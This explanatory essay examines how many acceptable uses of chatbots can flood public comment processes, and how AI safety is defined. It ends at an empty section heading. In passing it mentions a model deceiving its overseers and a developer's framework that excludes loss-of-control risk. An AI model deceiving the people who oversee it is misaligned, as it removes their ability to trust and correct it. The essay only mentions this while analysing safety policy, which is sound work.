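# Societal Harms from Present-Day Generative AI and the Definition of AI Safety

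## Harms that occur when generative AI works as intended

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The best-known kind is the large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, which learns to write fluent prose by training on vast amounts of text. AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from AI. Some of its members include all such harms in the field, while others include only catastrophes. Much of the field's work concerns systems that malfunction and people who abuse them. Generative AI can also cause harm when it works as intended and nobody abuses it. Many people use it for ordinary purposes, and although each use is acceptable on its own, together they can gradually weaken something everyone relies on, such as the scientific literature or a public consultation.

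### A flood of acceptable comments

Suppose a public agency proposes a rule and must read every comment the public sends. It receives tens of thousands, most of them drafted with a chatbot. Every sender is a real person who holds the view in the letter and chose to send it. No letter contains a falsehood or anything the chatbot's developer forbids. Yet the staff can no longer tell what the public thinks. They do not know whether ten thousand similar letters came from people who care a great deal or from people who spent thirty seconds on the matter, or whether an expert wrote a letter that sounds expert.

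American agencies work under similar rules. Federal law requires them to give notice of a proposed rule, take comments, and publish a final rule that responds to all the significant ones (Yale Journal on Regulation). These comments affect the final rules. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale et al., 2026) gathered 42.3 million comments from 44 federal agencies and used language models to match them to the provisions they concerned. Around 30% of commenters brought specialized knowledge. Agencies took wording directly from 10.8% of the comments matched to provisions they later modified, and from 26% of those matched to provisions they added.

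*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, contains the closest published version of the test case. It describes a hypothetical public comment process in which strong identity checks prevent anyone from posing as a crowd, but everyone uses AI ghostwriting. Officials have long treated coherence, polish, good arguments and volume as rough signs of how much people know and care. When everyone has a ghostwriter, those signs no longer track effort or knowledge, and officials can misread the public even though every submission is admissible.

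Something like this happened to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, after it proposed a rule on digital assets in August 2023. The rule drew 44,821 comments, according to *Tax Regulations* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Some commenters reported that they had used AI. Others complained that AI-written submissions had "spammed" the agency and would drown out their own. IRS officials told the auditors that AI writes a different comment for each person even when the point is the same. They said they must consider every unique comment, whoever or whatever wrote it, and cannot identify the ones AI helped to write. They also said that the volume did not substantially alter their timetable and that they had enough staff. This is evidence against the more pessimistic predictions about workload, but having enough staff does not restore the information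 that the effort of writing a comment used to provide.

A good objection to the test case is that a comment is not a vote. Marcum and Paine, who have both answered public comments in federal jobs, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the law does not require agencies to consider volume and that agencies look to the substance of distinct arguments. If comments were never used to measure public opinion, an agency loses little when they can no longer do so. Marcum and Paine also find that comment counts rarely reach six figures, and of ten tax rules that GAO picked at random, four drew five comments or fewer.

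The objection narrows the harm without removing it. Marcum and Paine accept that high counts can serve as a social barometer, and they describe the useful comments in a large docket as a weak signal that the total can mask. That signal is harder to find when the text varies, because agencies group comments by similar wording. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* warns that more varied comments will strain the tools they use to do this. AI drafting may also change what the comments contain. When Spangher and colleagues had language models critique proposed rules, only 18–30% of the feedback aligned with points that people had raised, and it was less specific and less grounded in evidence than people's comments. Most of the models agreed least with labor unions. The models were not helping people express their own grievances, so the result is at best weak evidence of how ghostwriting affects a docket.

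### Accidents, misuse and structure

In 2019, most discussions of AI risk divided harms into accidents and misuse. Accidents were harms from systems behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. Misuse was the unethical use of AI, for example to run automated phishing attacks. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, taken by a careless engineer or a malicious user. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which means examining how a technology changes everyone's incentives and environment.

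Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated such harms with the railways of 1914. On one prominent reading of the origins of the First World War, interlocking train schedules forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, yet they may have helped cause the war. Historians dispute this reading, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. Their AI examples were nuclear deterrence, cyber conflict, monopoly, job losses and privacy. They wrote before ChatGPT and did not discuss public comments.

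To tell these categories apart, one can ask what would happen if a single agent behaved differently. The change could greatly reduce the chance of harm from an accident or misuse, but it would leave a structural risk roughly the same. The comment case fits the structural description well. If any one commenter stopped using the chatbot, the docket would look the same. If one developer made its model more accurate, the letters would improve but the difficulty would remain. If that developer stopped its model from drafting comments at all, users could turn to a competitor. Only the agency could make a large difference on its own, by redesigning the consultation, which would be a change to the structure.

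The three headings overlap, because an apparent accident can have structural causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, and that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its rivals. A later explainer, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, concedes that a category of risks in which structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries. In the discussion under *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk), the researcher Rohin Shah said that "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. The comment case also fits that reading,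 so it is a cleaner test than the Uber crash.

### Error, misuse and the sum of acceptable uses

Public debate often conflates errors, misuse and the cumulative harm of acceptable uses, which call for different remedies. A chatbot that invents a legal citation has made an error. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), by the British civic technology charity mySociety, mentions submissions to public bodies that cite non-existent law. The robocalls that reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters in January 2024 were misuse. They imitated President Biden's voice, faked a local official's caller ID, and urged people to save their votes for November. The comment case is an example of cumulative harm, since it results from many uses that are each acceptable.

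Officials already make part of this distinction. As head of the White House office that reviews regulations, Revesz (2024) listed mass comments, computer-generated comments and falsely attributed comments as separate problems in *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process*. Of the three, only false attribution is inherently deceptive. A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require every agency to adopt a policy on computer-generated and mass comments.

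Actual cases are harder to classify. In June 2025 the board that regulates air pollution in the Los Angeles region voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. More than 20,000 opposing messages had come through CiviClick, a company that sells an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to a Los Angeles Times story that Government Technology ran as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Staff grew suspicious and contacted some of the senders, roughly 175 according to Planning Magazine. Five replied, of whom two confirmed their messages and three said they had sent nothing. That is too few to show whether most senders had approved their messages or the campaign had impersonated people on a large scale, and the agency never definitively concluded that AI had written the messages. The headline's "swayed" also goes beyond the evidence. Insiders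 thought the messages had influenced the board, but a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge and many opponents at the meeting objected to the cost.

The line also blurs when users knowingly accept an error rate. Suppose a drafting tool invents a citation in one letter out of 200, and each user knows this but reasonably decides that checking is not worth the trouble. An agency with 40,000 such letters then has about 200 false citations and cannot find them without checking every letter. The false citations are still errors, since neither the developer nor the users wanted them, but the users did intend to send the letters unchecked. *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence*, published by the ICO, the British freedom-of-information regulator, cautions requesters that AI tools can "introduce errors or create overly complex requests".

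One way to sort these mixed harms is to ask which would remain if every output were accurate and every sender honest. The harm from false citations would disappear, but the agency would still have trouble telling what the public thinks. The work of checking letters is an intermediate case, because readers who cannot tell reliable letters from unreliable ones have to check them all, however rare the unreliable ones become.

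Even when a model works as intended, the developers' intentions can have side effects. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues distinguish risks that persist however well a model follows its designers' aims, such as the flooded agency, from risks that the training itself produces. For example, training a model to be helpful and inoffensive can narrow the range of ideas it expresses, even if the developer gets exactly the model it wanted.

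### Institutions, knowledge and the scale of the harm

An institution is an organization or settled procedure through which people make joint decisions or resolve disputes, such as a court, agency, legislature or peer-reviewed scientific journal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues model governing institutions as a loop: the public sends in demands and information, and officials process them and return a decision with reasons that people can contest. An agency that misreads public comments will therefore tend to address the wrong concerns. Public information is the stock of news, official records and reference works that people can act on without investigating everything themselves. Knowledge production is the work of finding things out and checking them, as scientists and journalists do.

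Harms to these things are non-catastrophic in that they fall short of mass death or permanent collapse, but they can still be serious. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues place them among risks that are severe but not necessarily irreversible. The Los Angeles regulator had estimated that its rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths, so if misread messages did tip that vote, the harm was severe, even though a later board could vote again. Whether such harms can add up to a catastrophe is a separate dispute.

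Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across all cognitive work. A sub-AGI system is one that nobody has to assume meets this standard. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than the chatbots of 2023, and readers may disagree about whether they count as AGI. The comment case doesn't depend on the answer, because it requires only the ability to produce fluent text with little effort, which the 2023 chatbots already had. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists 84 surges in demand on public services that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI. In almost all of them, people submitted text from a language model and did the rest of the process by hand.

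Better models make fewer errors, but they also make it harder to tell a casual letter from a considered one. Agencies can use them too. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that AI group comments by the issues they raise and document how officials answered each objection. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that any such sorting system becomes a high-stakes filter whose mistakes determine who gets a hearing.

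### Four questions for the evidence

How much a study or an incident can establish about this kind of harm depends partly on whether the system worked as intended. Counts of invented citations measure error and counts of fake robocalls measure misuse. These counts may be alarming, but they don't show that acceptable uses cause harm. In the Los Angeles case, the surviving records don't show which kind of event took place.

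More letters are not a harm in themselves. The IRS received tens of thousands and still finished its rule more or less on time, so anyone who claims that the letters damaged a shared good has to point to something other than delay, such as officials' ability to find the comments that mattered.

The damage is hard to attribute to AI. Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau more than doubled in a year, from 3.2 million to 6.6 million. Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* that the bureau blamed credit repair firms and social media influencers for the rise, which might otherwise look like an effect of chatbots. In Britain, Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures from a dozen complaints bodies for *Generative complaints* and found a broad rise, but none of the bodies seems to have formally analyzed AI's part in it. Schmitz and colleagues started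 with 2,288 candidate services and kept fewer than one in twenty, mostly because the rest lacked an official or outside source that blamed AI. They make no causal claim even about the cases they kept.

One offsetting benefit is that generative AI can help people who used to struggle to write a complaint or a request for information, as Local Government Lawyer notes. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that public participation has long favored organized and well-resourced groups, so some of the signal that agencies stand to lose reflected who had the time and education to write. The size of the benefit also depends on the channel. mySociety distinguishes requests that help the wider public, such as a report of a pothole, from zero-sum contests such as planning disputes, where easier writing lets both sides escalate and leaves everyone with higher costs. A comment on a proposed rule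 helps everyone if it tells the agency a fact it lacked, but if it only adds to the count on its side, it invites the other side to do the same.

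## Arguments for broad and narrow definitions of AI safety

A researcher might apply for an AI safety grant to study how government agencies can keep learning from public comments now that anyone can draft one with a chatbot. Whether the project qualifies depends on how the funder defines AI safety. A broad definition covers all work to prevent or reduce harm from AI, while a catastrophic definition covers only or mainly very large or irreversible harms, usually from future systems. Some people who take the effect of chatbots on public comments seriously would still call this work something other than AI safety.

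### The broad definition and its rivals

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad definition, which they call the Safety Conception. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI systems. Under this definition, the field includes work on bias, misinformation and distortions of the democratic process as well as work on bioterrorism and rogue AI.

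They expect that many AI safety researchers would agree with this, but they complain that the field often behaves as if it were false. A researcher who sincerely accepts the broad definition in the abstract may still treat a paper on misinformation as outside the field. Even the Wikipedia article on AI safety begins with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then describes the field as particularly concerned with existential risk.

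Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the catastrophic definition is as old as the phrase "AI safety". One of their recent examples is a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, who describe the AI safety problem as the threat that advanced systems could end the human species or permanently disempower it. Other writers set a much lower threshold for catastrophe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their models are safe, cites a definition that starts at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths.

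The other rival is the engineering definition, which makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that if this meant only that both fields try to prevent harm, it would be the same as the broad definition. To differ, it has to restrict AI safety to work that uses engineering methods. It would then exclude theoretical arguments about whether intelligent agents tend to seek power and proposals to license large training runs, although AI safety researchers have produced plenty of both.

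### Two purposes and three imagined communities

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering, a philosophical method that asks which concept would best serve a given purpose, instead of counting how people use the term "AI safety." They want a definition to explain what unites the field's central research programs and to help reduce the harm AI causes. They think a definition can affect harm indirectly, by influencing which projects get priority and which experts governments consult.

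On explanation, they observe that a philosopher studying power-seeking and an engineer building a detector for unusual inputs have little in common except the aim of preventing harm. They think the catastrophic definition fits the field badly because most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models. Whether a model resists adversarial inputs matters for both small and large harms. They add that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training text, and that a field that handles the two separately will miss the shared cause. They argue that a definition wider than the broad one would also fail, since it would include projects that have nothing to do with harm.

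A defender of the catastrophic definition could say that experiments on present models count whenever they teach us something about future ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this needs the extra premise that the lessons will carry over, which mostly people who already hold the catastrophic view will bother to state. Two teams could therefore run similar experiments and only one would get credit for safety research. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to their own definition, which refers to aims. Two teams could publish the same result on making a model more robust, and only the team that did the work to prevent harm, rather than to sell the model to banks, would be doing AI safety.

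On harm reduction, they compare three imagined research communities:

| Community | How it ranks projects | Whom governments consult |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Scenario | By expected reduction in harm from AI | Anyone who knows how to reduce such harm |
| Catastrophic Scenario | By expected reduction in catastrophic harm from future systems | Experts on catastrophic harm from future systems |
| Engineering Scenario | By expected reduction in harm, provided the methods are recognizably engineering | Engineers who know how to reduce harm |

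The two restricted communities would pass over some useful projects and ignore some knowledgeable people. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the Safe Scenario would prevent more harm than either of them or any other way of setting priorities.

### Ideal and real research communities

This conclusion follows almost by construction, because a community that picks the best projects from the full list cannot do worse than one that picks the best from part of it. The comparison does not show whether adopting the broad definition would bring about the Safe Scenario. A definition determines which projects may compete for money, but a committee still has to choose among them. Committees in a broad field might choose by fashion or ease of publication, while those in a narrow field might choose carefully among fewer candidates. A fairer test would compare a real broad community with a real narrow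 one, both with ordinary committees and politics, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer no evidence of that kind.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also judge each research community by the harm it prevents on its own. A cardiology department ignores cancer, but patients are no worse off as long as the hospital has oncologists. Similarly, if AI safety researchers leave flooded agencies to administrative lawyers and AI ethics researchers, the public may be no worse off. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's best answer is that boundaries between fields affect who gets to advise governments. If ministers set up institutes and summits for AI safety but none for AI ethics, researchers outside AI safety lose influence. Whether ministers do this is a factual question, and the answer could differ between countries.

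"Merit" is also hard to define. To compare a flooded court docket with a small chance of extinction, a committee needs a common scale and probability estimates. One member might put the risk of extinction at one in ten, while another might regard it as science fiction. Both could honestly rank projects by expected harm reduction and reach opposite rankings, so the broad definition would not settle their dispute.

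Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the worry that catastrophic risk would lose priority in a broad field, and reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. They argue that if work on catastrophes reduces harm more than other work does, a community that ranks by merit will put it first. If it reduces harm less, the Catastrophic Scenario was already the more dangerous one. They suspect that work on catastrophes will turn out to reduce harm less, but they give no estimate to support this.

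The reply works for the ideal community, but the worry is that real committees may undervalue dangers that are unlikely and hard to measure. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves give a reason for this worry when they note that technical work is much easier to do and assess on systems that already exist. They count this in favor of the broad definition. But a funder may prefer a project on misinformation to one on superintelligence only because the misinformation results can be checked this year and the superintelligence results cannot.

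### The case for a narrow definition

*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument for a narrow definition. Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than a decade, said that keeping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to use AI for fair loans are different problems, and that people think better about different problems when those problems have different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, similarly advised people worried about deepfakes to talk about deepfakes.

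The two problems call for different skills. A researcher on fair lending needs loan records and a knowledge of discrimination law, which are little help in finding out whether a model would deceive its overseers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's point about shared causes partly answers this, since a better understanding of how training text affects a model could help with both hate speech and bomb recipes. Their point is weakest for structural harms. The agency was flooded because thousands of people have the same convenient tool, and no amount of research on the inside of the model would give officials back the information they lost. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini also regard some catastrophes, such as permanent political disempowerment, as larger versions of familiar social harms, which links the two problems in another way.

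A second concern is that a broad definition lets easy or popular work crowd out urgent work. Albergotti compared AI safety with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US agency that protects workers from physical harm, and asked readers to imagine it also preventing discrimination, retraining laid-off workers and cutting carbon emissions. No single body could do all that well. The analogy supports a division of labor, but that works only if other bodies do the other jobs. The United States has a separate agency for workplace discrimination but none for the effects of chatbots on public consultations.

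Crowding out can also happen through politics. Albergotti reported that someone who attended a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee feared that if safety covers content moderation as well as bioweapons, opponents of content moderation may also turn against work on bioweapons. Early in the second Trump administration, the policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* that something like this had happened. Ball wrote that the Biden administration's definition, which ranged from algorithmic bias to extinction, had made an effective policy agenda impossible and the whole topic polarizing. Many people in Washington believed that the institute was involved in making AI "woke", although most of its staff worried about catastrophic risks and Ball knew of no publication that fit that description.

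This is one observer's reading of Washington, and it is a stronger argument against mixing catastrophic risk with divisive topics than against a broad definition. Ball wanted the institute to take on more work eventually, including better ways to test whether an AI system is reliable enough for a hospital's paperwork. Alondra Nelson, who led the Biden White House's work on an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that several of the broader concerns, including young people's mental health and fraud against the elderly, have some support in both parties.

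Perhaps the best argument for a narrow definition is accountability. Albergotti described the US institute's mandate as ranging from nuclear weapons to privacy to workforce skills. An institute with such a broad mandate could report a successful year because it had published a guide to privacy, even if it had achieved nothing on nuclear weapons. Legislators can check that an institute has tested whether new models could help with biological weapons, but they can't check that it has made AI safe in every sense. After the 2023 AI summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, interpret this remark and Albergotti's analogy as expressing the same two worries, that a wider concept will overload the discipline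 and that it will become too vague to use.

Fearnley and Habli don't take sides on whether broadening the definition of AI safety is good. One benefit they describe, which bears directly on accountability, is that as "safety" comes to cover more, developers have to specify which harms they mean and explain why those matter for their system. A long list of harms, each with its own test and a named official in charge, would be easier to enforce than a short remit to prevent "catastrophe" that never defines the word. A broad remit can therefore avoid vagueness by being specific, but its cost is harder to avoid because every item on the list needs staff and money.

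Later advocates of a more focused agenda differ in how much they want to exclude. In *Breaking Down AI Safety*, Hung (2025) argues that the agenda of the international AI summits has grown so wide that it dilutes attention and leads to shallow engagement. But Hung defines AI safety broadly and wants specialized working groups alongside the large forums, a position compatible with everything Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose.

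*The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) urges policy organizations to make sure their members mention extinction whenever they talk to politicians. Alfour works with ControlAI, a group that campaigns about extinction risk. Some people had advised the group to focus on "current issues" instead, and Alfour considers its results proof that they were wrong: in little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 have supported its campaign. This is good evidence that lawmakers will put their names to a warning about extinction, but it doesn't show that a broader message would have won fewer of them, since nobody tried one on a comparable group.

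Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* draws nearly the opposite lesson, that a technical community focused on existential risk raised the alarm before it had built a coalition with wide appeal. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) responds to the claim that talk of extinction usefully focuses attention and funding. Kasirzadeh accepts that focus has value but argues that it backfires when it crowds out other research or makes the public distrust AI governance. Visible progress on near-term problems, Kasirzadeh adds, could help sustain funding for distant ones. None of these writers measures the effect they predict.

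A related charge is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people, in which reading about extinction did not make people less concerned about immediate harms. This suggests the public can worry about both. The experiment doesn't show whether the two causes compete for grant money and parliamentary time, which are more limited than worry.

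Both sides also appeal to history. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* recounts how people worried about extinction first called themselves AI safety advocates, then gave up the name after groups with smaller concerns had taken it over. Yudkowsky guessed that the takeover was deliberate. Nelson, however, told Albergotti that the term had always covered a mixture of issues and that the British government tried to narrow it in 2023. The early record partly supports each side. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), which set much of the technical agenda, dealt with unintended and harmful behavior from poorly designed systems, whether or not it was catastrophic. Who used the term first has little bearing on which meaning would be more useful now.

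### Other names for the same harms

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and safety in AI, mentions the question of whether air pollution is a matter of car safety. A car that runs as its maker intended still pollutes, and the damage comes from millions of cars together, as in the case of the flooded agency. The United States has one agency for crash standards and another for exhaust fumes, so pollution is regulated even though it isn't classed as a safety issue. Someone can therefore believe that generative AI damages institutions and still think "AI safety" is the wrong heading for that damage.

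The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2025), in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, prefers the term "responsible AI" for discussing all harms from AI. Ng argues that safety is sometimes a property of a thing and sometimes of its use. An airplane that is likely to crash even with a skilled pilot is unsafe in itself, while the safety of a laptop depends on what its owner does with it. Ng considers AI to be like the laptop and concludes that people should discourage harmful applications, such as deepfake pornography and unreliable medical diagnoses, instead of trying to make the technology safe. Ng also hopes that the change of term will speed up AI's benefits, and blames the 2023 summit for slowing European development.

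The analogy is debatable because a model that misleads a careful user looks more like the faulty airplane. The term "responsible AI" also fits the flooded agency poorly. It directs attention to whoever builds or uses an application, but drafting a sincere letter to an agency is not irresponsible, and one person refraining from it would not stop the flood. The label suits misuse and careless products better than harm that no single user causes.

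In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) coin the word "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording replaces checking, so that people feel they know something without having evaluated it. On their account, even a correct answer may do damage if it gets people and institutions used to accepting fluent answers in place of justified ones.

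They ask governments to invest in a classification of epistemic risks, meaning risks to how people form and justify beliefs. It would be separate from the usual classifications of safety risks, which they say emphasize toxic content, malicious use and direct harms. The new classification would include the decline of norms of justification, the use of plausibility as a basis for official decisions, and the replacement of peer review and second opinions by a single chatbot. Regulators could then match safeguards to the epistemic risks involved, even when a chatbot's output is neither offensive nor dangerous.

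The wider argument for the proposal rests on the claim that language models have no beliefs and cannot evaluate evidence, which many researchers would dispute. The proposal doesn't need this claim, because if officials stop checking answers that read well, institutional checks weaken regardless of what happens inside the model. A separate list of risks also doesn't require a separate field. A supporter of the broad definition could include the list in AI safety, and the remaining disagreement would be about who maintains and funds it.

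### Power and legitimacy

Harding and Kirk-Giannini list questions about AI that fall outside the broad definition of AI safety, to show that the definition isn't trivial. These questions have little to do with reducing harm, and they concern power and legitimacy, justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and transparency where people value it for its own sake. In their account, safety research generally assumes that some outcome is harmful and looks for ways to prevent it. Work that disputes whether the outcome is a harm, or whether anyone can measure it, often belongs elsewhere.

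Suppose an agency has an AI system summarize all the public comments on a proposed rule, and it does this so well that the final rule is as good as any the staff could have written. Nobody breathes dirtier air or pays a higher tax as a result. A commenter might still object that she had a right to be heard by an official, or that whoever controls the summaries has gained power that nobody voted to give them. These objections concern legitimacy, and they apply even if the system never causes a bad decision.

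Harding and Kirk-Giannini nevertheless count distortions of the democratic process and private concentration of power as clearly part of AI safety. The two positions are consistent if a distortion is a safety matter insofar as it harms someone, while the question of who is entitled to decide belongs to political philosophy. The grant application about public comments would then qualify if the project aimed to prevent bad rules, but not if it aimed to determine whether the agency still had the authority to make them. A real project might well do both, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that one piece of work can belong to more than one field.

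Critics sometimes say that the language of safety turns questions of power into questions of harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini avoid this by leaving questions of power to other fields. In practice it may happen anyway, if funding goes mainly to safety and researchers who study legitimacy have to describe their subject as a harm to get it. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, would instead redefine safety. They argue that companies and governments use advanced technologies to pursue power and profit at the expense of democracy and human rights, and that making AI safe includes protecting those values.

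Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, makes a different criticism, about hidden harm. Deepak P. suggests that people ordinarily call something safe when nothing unexpected or undesirable visibly happens. Suppose an AI system rejects a job applicant for reasons that track her race or sex. The system has no bug that testers would find, and no hacker has interfered with it. If it doesn't explain its decision, she may never learn that she has grounds for complaint, and the employer can go on calling the system safe. Deepak P. therefore wants developers to disclose their code and data, the system's objectives, and a justification for each decision. Without such disclosure, the label "safe" can make exploitative systems look respectable.

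This argument counts against the way governments and companies talked about safety around the 2023 summit more than against the broad definition, under which hidden discrimination is plainly a harm to prevent. Deepak P.'s evidence that safety talk had already weakened regulation is thin. The evidence is a comparison of the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act, where "safety" mostly meant the safety of people, with a 2023 press release about ensuring that AI "is safe", and a press release shows little about what a law requires. But the warning does apply to the flooded agency, because officials who misread the public may never find out.

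### What depends on the label

Funding is the most obvious stake in how AI safety is defined. Lazar and Nelson observed in 2023 that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks are serious but objects to the outsized attention that superintelligence receives. It cites the grants OpenAI has offered since 2023 for research on aligning superhuman systems as an example of how this framing directs resources. These cases show funding going to one conception of safety, but not that the same money would otherwise have gone to research on public institutions.

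The label also affects where researchers publish and whom they work with. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want work on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, and they want AI companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures how far apart the AI safety and ethics research communities are. It sorts 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword and maps their co-authorships. 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, and about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two.

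The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest, since 51% of authors with at least two papers in the collection had used keywords from both lists. Even under a shared name, differences in training and method could keep the communities apart. If they stay separate, their relative size matters. *Whose Safety?* (2026) finds that safety is overtaking ethics in mainstream AI venues and warns that safety's narrower idea of harm could become the default for evaluating AI in general.

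Governments use the label to decide what their experts work on. When the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, it limited itself to harms with a clear perpetrator, such as cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*. It explicitly excluded bias and freedom of speech. The new remit isn't limited to catastrophic harms, since it includes ordinary fraud. But requiring a perpetrator excludes the flooded agency, because nobody in that case did anything wrong.

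A loosely defined common term has some political uses. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) calls safety a "boundary object", an idea that lets different groups cooperate without agreeing on a definition. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI put civil rights, labor and biosecurity under the word "safety". The paper also shows a drawback, which is that a model could count as safe under California's SB 1047, a bill aimed at mass casualties and huge financial losses, but fail the White House's principles on discrimination. A company can then choose the definition that its product meets.

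Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that, under the catastrophic definition, developers could easily claim to care about safety by talking about distant dangers while resisting rules for the products they sell today. Fearnley and Habli cite work by Ren and colleagues on "safetywashing", in which a company presents a general improvement in its model's abilities as progress on safety. A broad definition makes safetywashing easier because it counts more qualities as part of safety.

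Precise criteria make a claim easier to check, but they can also determine in advance which harms a company has to consider. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which considers a risk only if it is plausible, catastrophic, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The assessors gave the developer 10% for its explanation of the risks it had excluded, which included persuasion and loss of control. The policy would also exclude a gradual loss of officials' ability to understand the public, however severe, if a later government could repair it, because the harm would be neither instantaneous nor impossible to remedy.

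## Harm and failure in safety engineering

Engineers who work on aircraft, cars and nuclear plants have long defined a system as safe if it is free from unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm, and harm means damage to human health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli use this definition as their baseline because it dominates in industry and underlies international standards, including IEC 61508 for safety-related electronics and ISO 26262 for cars. They acknowledge that some safety scientists prefer other definitions.

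The word "unacceptable" is there because engineers can rarely remove a risk completely. A nuclear plant always has some chance of a radioactive spill, so someone has to decide how small that chance must be. Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on where and how people use the system. A chatbot that is safe for planning a holiday may be unsafe for calculating a child's dose of medicine.

The engineering definition of AI safety adopts this idea of harm along with the discipline's methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that the definition excludes much of what AI safety researchers do, but it also raises a problem specific to structural harm. In the case of the agency flooded with chatbot-drafted comments, nothing malfunctions, and the damage is to officials' knowledge of what the public thinks. Safety engineers can readily account for harm without a malfunction, but their usual list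 of harms does not include damage to knowledge.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a pioneer of system safety, argues that accidents can arise from interactions among parts that all work, as well as from broken parts or careless operators. Control Global's *Lessons from Texas City* summarizes her model, in which safety depends on constraints on how the parts behave together. For example, in a chemical reactor, water must be flowing into the condenser, which cools the vapor, whenever catalyst enters the reactor.

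Suppose a computer controls a reactor's catalyst and water valves, and its program opens the catalyst valve a few minutes before the water valve because nobody told the programmer that the order mattered. Both valves open on command, the sensors give correct readings, and the software meets its specification, but the reactor overheats. More reliable valves would not have prevented this. The designers needed to recognize that the water valve must open first and build that constraint into the program.

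Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies Leveson's work to AI and concludes that high reliability is neither sufficient for safety nor always necessary. A system of perfectly reliable parts can still cause an accident. Conversely, weather forecasts in aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because crews get updated measurements and pilots train for sudden changes. Dobbe's own example of a reliable but dangerous system is accurate facial recognition used by someone who wants to persecute a minority. That is misuse, so the reactor is a better example of unintended harm.

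The flooded agency resembles the reactor. Every part works, but the old procedure depended on an unwritten condition, that a well-argued letter took some knowledge or effort to write, and chatbots removed it. Under system safety, the fact that the technology worked is therefore not enough reason to exclude the case.

The comparison is limited because the reactor's designers could have put the valves in the right order, whereas nobody designed the combination of chatbots, advocacy groups and public agencies. System safety can explain how such a harm arises even when no single engineer can prevent it.

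### Institutions as a cause of harm and as a thing harmed

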